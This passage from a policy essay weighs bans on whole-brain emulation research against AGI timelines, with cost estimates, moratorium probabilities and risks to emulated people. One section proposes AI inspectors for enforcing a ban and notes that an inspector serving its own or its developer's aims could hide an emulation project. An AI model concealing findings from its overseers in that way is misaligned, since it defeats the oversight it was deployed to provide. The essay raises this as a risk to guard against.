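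Someone else may discover the brain's "core algorithm" without an emulation project. Benson-Tilsen says that a company called Flourish has $500 million and is looking for it. He concedes that if Flourish succeeded, an emulation project would have little left to reveal, and racing to finish a human emulation might be worthwhile.

### Mapping the brain to make AI safer

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but he defends making a connectome. He believes the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would want to copy. He thinks deeper regions such as the hypothalamus contain the circuits for innate drives, which he hopes to imitate in AI.

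Byrnes argues that a whole-brain connectome would add little to what AI developers can already learn about the cortex from tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a detailed map of one piece of it. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it does not show how the cortex learns. Innate drives, such as compassion, come from a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten more groups each year. At that rate, three thousand groups would take three centuries, so he wants a complete map to identify which ones to study. He doubts that AI companies will do this work themselves, because they can build AGI without understanding compassion.

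Benson-Tilsen does not know whether a connectome alone would help AI developers, and he doubts that studying drives would do much for safety. He also distrusts anyone who offers a large gain in safety for a small acceleration of AI, because people who made such offers have often been wrong, and funders could not tell in advance. He compares the situation to a used-car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, but not one the buyer can identify. Byrnes replied that somebody still has to judge each proposal on its merits. Refusing any research with even a tiny chance of helping AI developers would rule out nearly all published AI safety work.

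Byrnes's division of the brain would help anyone drafting a ban. If the aim is to keep the brain's learning methods away from AI developers, studies of how cortical neurons change with experience need tighter control than maps of the hypothalamus. But his project would leave behind a scan of somebody's whole brain, which a thief or a later government could use once cell models existed.

### When a temporary ban would be enough

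If the main danger is what AI developers could learn from partial emulations, a ban only has to keep those results from them until the results no longer matter, even if emulation is developed later. The results would stop mattering once people knew how to make AGI safe, or once somebody had built AGI by another route.

A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, but it would probably fail within fifty. If AGI is ten years away, such a ban could hold until AGI arrives, even though it would almost certainly fail eventually. If governments paused AI for fifty years, the ban on emulation research would have to last just as long. The ban would also matter more during a pause, because a learning method leaked from emulation research could help somebody break the pause.

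The chance that a ban fails is probably higher than 2% a year. One good paper about how neurons learn would defeat a ban on partial results, even if no one had built the working emulation needed to defeat a ban on human emulation. A law against running human emulations would not stop such a paper. The ban would have to cover research on cell models, which is the hardest part to police.

It would also block the work that Hanson most wants to speed up. He fears a sudden explosion in the number of emulations if cell models come last, while Benson-Tilsen fears that AI developers will use cell models to learn how the brain learns, so no policy on cell models can satisfy both. If AGI is likely to come first, Benson-Tilsen's concern seems more urgent, because the research could affect how soon AGI arrives, whereas the surplus of chips behind Hanson's concern would matter for emulation only later.

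### Why AGI will probably come first

Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, even a generic one, is the late 2040s. Forecasts of AGI range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later, partly because forecasters define it differently. Binder expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Byrnes thinks it is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within twenty years. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is more likely than not to take longer, and says that nobody agrees with him. Even on his view, emulation would come first only if the optimistic forecasts for emulation were roughly right.

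Caviola and Saad's expert survey is further, though indirect, evidence that advanced AI will come first. Most respondents expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning, but an AI could be conscious without being an AGI, or the reverse.

Emulation could still come before advanced AI if governments halted AI development for decades while brain research continued, or if investors spent on emulation what they now spend on AI. Binder agrees that hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation much sooner, but thinks nobody is likely to spend that much before AGI arrives.

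He then asks how soon emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. AI could design the experiments and trace the neurons almost immediately, but some of the work would still depend on living cells and preserved tissue. The table gives his estimates.

| Stage | Time needed | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out how neurons change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
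| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each attempt takes weeks or months, and the first will probably reveal mistakes |
| Scanning a person | 2 to 4 months | Technicians or robots have to prepare, slice and image the whole brain |

The stages mostly have to follow one another, so together they take 7 to 20 months. Binder considers about six months the most optimistic total and says it could easily take more than a year. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey first.

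The gap between AGI and emulation looks like at least a year. By Binder's figures, scanning a brain in three months would require about 64,000 microscopes, and the world now makes only a few hundred of the relevant kinds a year. In an essay listed on his AI Frontiers author page, he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Microscope production would have to grow much faster than that to supply enough within a year. Several years therefore seems more likely, unless somebody with AGI prioritizes emulation.

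The first emulations would also be expensive. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. Binder estimates that today's AI can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours, which makes the emulation about a million times as expensive. If the price of computing halved every two years, an hour of emulation would cost $200 after about 15 years, which is Binder's figure for an hour of a senior professional's time, but AI would also have become cheaper by then.

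### What early research would change

If AGI could do most of the work of developing emulation, research done beforehand would save little time. Binder estimates that everything the emulation field achieves before AGI would shorten the work afterwards by only half a month to three months, depending on how far away AGI is. An extra $100 million would save at most about nine days.

He calculates what those nine days would be worth in the situation where he thinks they could matter most, when governments have recognised that AI is becoming too dangerous and have agreed to a global moratorium on developing it further. Suppose emulation is T months away and the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. If the investment brings emulation forward by Δ months, it helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed in the last Δ months before emulation would otherwise have been ready,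 which has a probability of approximately hΔ × exp(−hT).

The formula peaks when h is 1/T. The investment matters less if the moratorium is so stable that it would last long enough anyway, or so unstable that it would collapse too soon regardless. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, the peak is 0.9%. Binder uses 0.3%, since h is unlikely to be exactly 1/T.

He then multiplies this by three guesses. He puts a 10% chance on emulations being useful for safety in principle, and a 10% chance on international politics allowing a moratorium if they were. He assumes that getting emulations before the moratorium collapsed would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. The product is 3 in a million. On this estimate, $100 million is a poor investment, although he thinks the first $10 million might be worthwhile.

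The result depends most on when the moratorium begins. Binder assumes that AI able to do most of the research already exists and that scientists may use it, so emulation takes only 12 months. If governments halted AI before that point, people would have to do the research themselves. Suppose this took twenty years, or fifteen with a large programme. If the moratorium had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of it collapsing between years fifteen and twenty would be about 10%, more than thirty times Binder's figure. The programme would cost far more than $100 million, but early research would no longer be nearly worthless.

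He also leaves the harm from faster AI out of this calculation because he considers an acceleration of less than a day negligible, but that harm may be larger than the benefit. McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point. At that rate, losing 0.8 days would raise the risk by about 22 in a million, seven times the investment's benefit of 3 in a million. Both figures are tiny and rest on guesses, but they give some support to Benson-Tilsen's view that the research does more harm than good.

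### How AGI could end a ban or enforce it

If Binder is right that ten years of emulation research before AGI would save two months, a ban that stopped all such research for those ten years and lapsed when AGI arrived would delay the first human emulation by about two months.

In some ways, the ban would be harder to enforce after AGI. A secret project could use AGI instead of recruiting from the few hundred specialists, who might refuse to take part or report it. Robots could replace most of the laboratory staff. Binder estimates that the fastest possible programme would need about $10 billion of equipment, which many governments and some companies could afford. However, the microscopes would still be hard to hide.

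AGI could also make a ban much easier to enforce. Thousands of copies of an AI could check every order for lasers and cameras, watch every large laboratory and examine the software on every cluster of chips. Companies would hate to show that software to human inspectors from a rival country, but an AI inspector could read it, report only whether it contained an emulation, and then be deleted to protect trade secrets. Unlike the emulated inspectors that Shulman proposed, AI inspectors could enforce a ban on the first emulation.

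Salamon mentions a "stable cessation of research" as one way a world with emulations might avoid developing AGI, but does not explain how it would happen. Inspection by advanced AI is a plausible mechanism, and it could stop emulation research too. If a ban started with a 2% yearly chance of failure and AI inspectors halved that chance every five years, the ban would have about an 87% chance of never failing. This would require the improvement to continue indefinitely and the inspectors to have access to every country.

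The AI would also have to be reliable, because an inspector that served its own aims, or those of the company that trained it, could hide an emulation project instead of reporting it. Even if it were reliable, a government that could find every emulation could use the same system to find dissidents. Enforcement could therefore bring about the totalitarian outcome on Salamon's list. A government with that much power might also keep emulation for itself instead of banning it.

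AGI seems more likely to end a ban on emulation than to make it permanent. A single government or company could use AGI to build an emulation, but permanent enforcement would require every government and company to accept inspection, or one of them to dominate the rest. There might be little time to arrange either, since emulation could be possible a year or so after AGI arrived. Still, AGI offers the most credible route to permanent prevention, because human inspectors could hardly keep up such close surveillance forever.

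### How dangerous emulation would be after AGI

If AGI came first, much of what people fear from emulation would already have happened. AI would have displaced office workers at a much lower cost, so a few emulations at $40,000 an hour would make little difference to employment. Brain research could no longer make AGI arrive sooner, although it might still improve existing AI.

Emulations would also add less to a dictator's power if advanced AI came first. A ruler who wanted loyal police or administrators could run thousands of AI copies for the price of one emulated officer. He might still trust the officer more, but Binder argues that engineers can examine and test an AI far more thoroughly than a person, and that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy human might not stay trustworthy in the strange conditions of emulation. An early copy might also be so inaccurate that it behaved as if drunk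 or insane.

The danger to emulated people would remain. A thief who wanted to torture or interrogate a particular person would not accept an AI as a substitute, and cheaper chips would make the crime affordable to more people. AI could help thieves break into the archives where scans were stored, though it could also help guard them. AGI might also make emulation cheaper in ways that harmed the people copied. Engineers could train a smaller program to imitate an emulation, but to capture how someone's beliefs and memories change, they might have to run the original emulation for years of subjective time. Binder notes that it would be morally troubling to put a person through those years to produce training data.

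If advanced AI came first, it would already have changed the economy and the balance of power, so the sudden economic and military changes that worry Eckersley and Sandberg would be less important. The later arrival of emulation would then mainly affect how many emulated people could be abused and whether laws existed to protect them. If people still controlled AI, they could use the delay to write those laws and secure the computers with its help. If they had lost control of it, their preferences about emulation would probably no longer matter.

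Emulation would be much more dangerous in a world that had halted AI development before AGI but left brain research alone. Emulated people might then be the most capable minds that computers could run. After a decade of growth at the recent rate, the world's AI chips could run about 7 million emulations. Owners who could no longer use their chips to develop AI would have a strong reason to run emulations on them, and some of those emulations could work on AGI in secret. Binder thinks emulations also have their best chance of making AI safer in this kind of world. Governments negotiating a moratorium on AI would therefore need to decide, before anyone had a working emulation, whether the moratorium covered emulation too.
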